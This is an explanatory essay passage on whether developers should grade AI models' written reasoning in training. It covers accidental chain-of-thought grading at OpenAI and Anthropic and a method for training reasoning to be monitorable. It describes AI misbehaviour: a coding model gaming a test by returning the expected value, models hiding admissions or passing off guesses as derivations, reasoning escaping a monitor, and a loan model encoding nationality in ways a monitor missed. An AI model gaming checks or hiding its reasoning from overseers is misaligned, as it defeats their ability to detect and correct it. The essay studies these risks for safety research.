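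Exact checks on the chess model's claims made its analysis more accurate and brought its moves into line with that analysis. The results above seem to be evidence against step supervision because it also trains on what the model writes, but the effect of such training depends on what the model has to do to score better.

Suppose a coding model writes, "The list has 12 entries. I can't handle the last case, so I'll return the value that the test expects." A program can check the first sentence by counting the entries. If there are 11, the model can avoid losing marks only by writing 11 or making no claim about the number. The second sentence is true, so penalizing it punishes an accurate report of a bad action. The model can avoid that penalty by not taking the shortcut or by leaving out the sentence, and leaving it out doesn't lower its score on the task.

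In practice the distinction is less clear, because scoring a step also influences how the model writes it. For example, a model might write, "I can't derive this, so I'll guess 12 and see if it fits." A strict grader of mathematical steps would correctly mark that as unjustified, so the model would score better by presenting the guess as a derivation. A reward meant to encourage correct reasoning would then also penalise the model for admitting that it guessed.

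Step scores can also encourage a model to write sound steps that don't affect its answer. Exact checks reduce the first risk if they score only the claims a program can verify. They don't remove the second risk, so developers still have to test whether changing a step changes the answer.

### Should developers grade written reasoning?

*The Most Forbidden Technique*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, takes the strictest position. It argues that developers should train on the final output alone, because they use the model's reasoning to find out whether it is misbehaving. If they train on the reasoning, they teach the model to defeat that check, and they lose sight of its conduct where they most need to see it. Leaving the reasoning alone also keeps it independent of the reward, so when a model that nobody has trained to sound honest writes that it is going to cheat, there is little reason to doubt it.

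The rule is hard to keep, even for companies that want to. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, OpenAI discovered that some of the models grading its training runs could see the reasoning. The same thing had happened at Anthropic in 8% of the training episodes for three models.

OpenAI looked for damage and concluded there was probably little. Redwood, an AI safety research group, mostly agreed. The graders gave similar scores with and without the reasoning, and a general measure of how well monitors could read the models barely changed. But Redwood points out that a grader might react only to something very rare, such as a model mentioning a goal it shouldn't have. That would barely affect the average scores, but enough training could still teach the model to stop mentioning it. The reviewer put the chance of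 something like this at perhaps 3%.

How much such an accident matters depends on what the developer uses the reasoning for. In an earlier post, *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Redwood observed that Anthropic's case that its models were safe did not rely heavily on reading their reasoning. OpenAI has relied on it more.

Ungraded reasoning doesn't stay informative by itself, which is the first argument for grading it. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites an experiment in which rewarding only correct answers kept accuracy the same but made the reasoning 10 to 14 points less faithful to how the model reached its answers. According to Redwood, training on outputs can also spill over into the reasoning, and a new model that learns from an older model's text may pick up the older model's habits. The reviewer therefore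 thinks outside critics would be wrong to concentrate on keeping graders away from the reasoning.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published in November, predicts that the problem will get worse. It tracks two warning signs: how well a model can solve problems without writing any reasoning, and how well it can control what its reasoning looks like. Better basic training and some design changes raise the first, while reinforcement learning and training on model-written text can raise the second. Both measures are imperfect. In September, Constantin's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) reported safety researchers' concerns that OpenAI's Astra did less of its reasoning in visible text.

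If the text is going to change anyway, developers might do better to push it in a useful direction. DeepSeek did this in a small way when it rewarded R1 for keeping to one language. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, go further and reward reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. For a prompt $X$, reasoning $Z$ and output $O$, they try to increase

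$$I(O;Z\mid X)$$

which is how much the reasoning reveals about the output beyond what the prompt already does. The model writes several attempts at the same prompt, and software works out how probable each output is after each piece of reasoning. Suppose there are two attempts, and an output has a probability of 90% after its own reasoning and 10% after the other. The average is 50%, so its own reasoning supplies about $\log_2(0.9/0.5) = 0.85$ bits. If the two pieces of reasoning were equally vague, the figure would be zero.

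The reward changes only how the model writes its reasoning. A separate term keeps the outputs close to what they were before, so the model can't score better just by becoming more predictable. The reward also stops rising once the reasoning is informative enough, which focuses training on the vaguest cases.

The method needs no monitor and no labels for good or bad conduct, so it gives the model no list of admissions to avoid. It was tried on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, in one case because the model had been trained against a monitor. According to Bakker and Anwar's summary of the paper (2026), the method improved monitoring in all three. It also made unsafe responses easier to predict in models whose reasoning had not been degraded.

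This is the best argument so far that some grading can help, and it is compatible with a ban on penalising what a model discloses. But as with concept models, information can be present in a form that people don't recognise. The loan model conveyed an applicant's nationality through the tone of its summary, which was highly informative about the decision but which the monitor couldn't detect. Predicting an output also doesn't explain it. "I will reject this application" would earn nearly the full reward without helping the applicant understand why.
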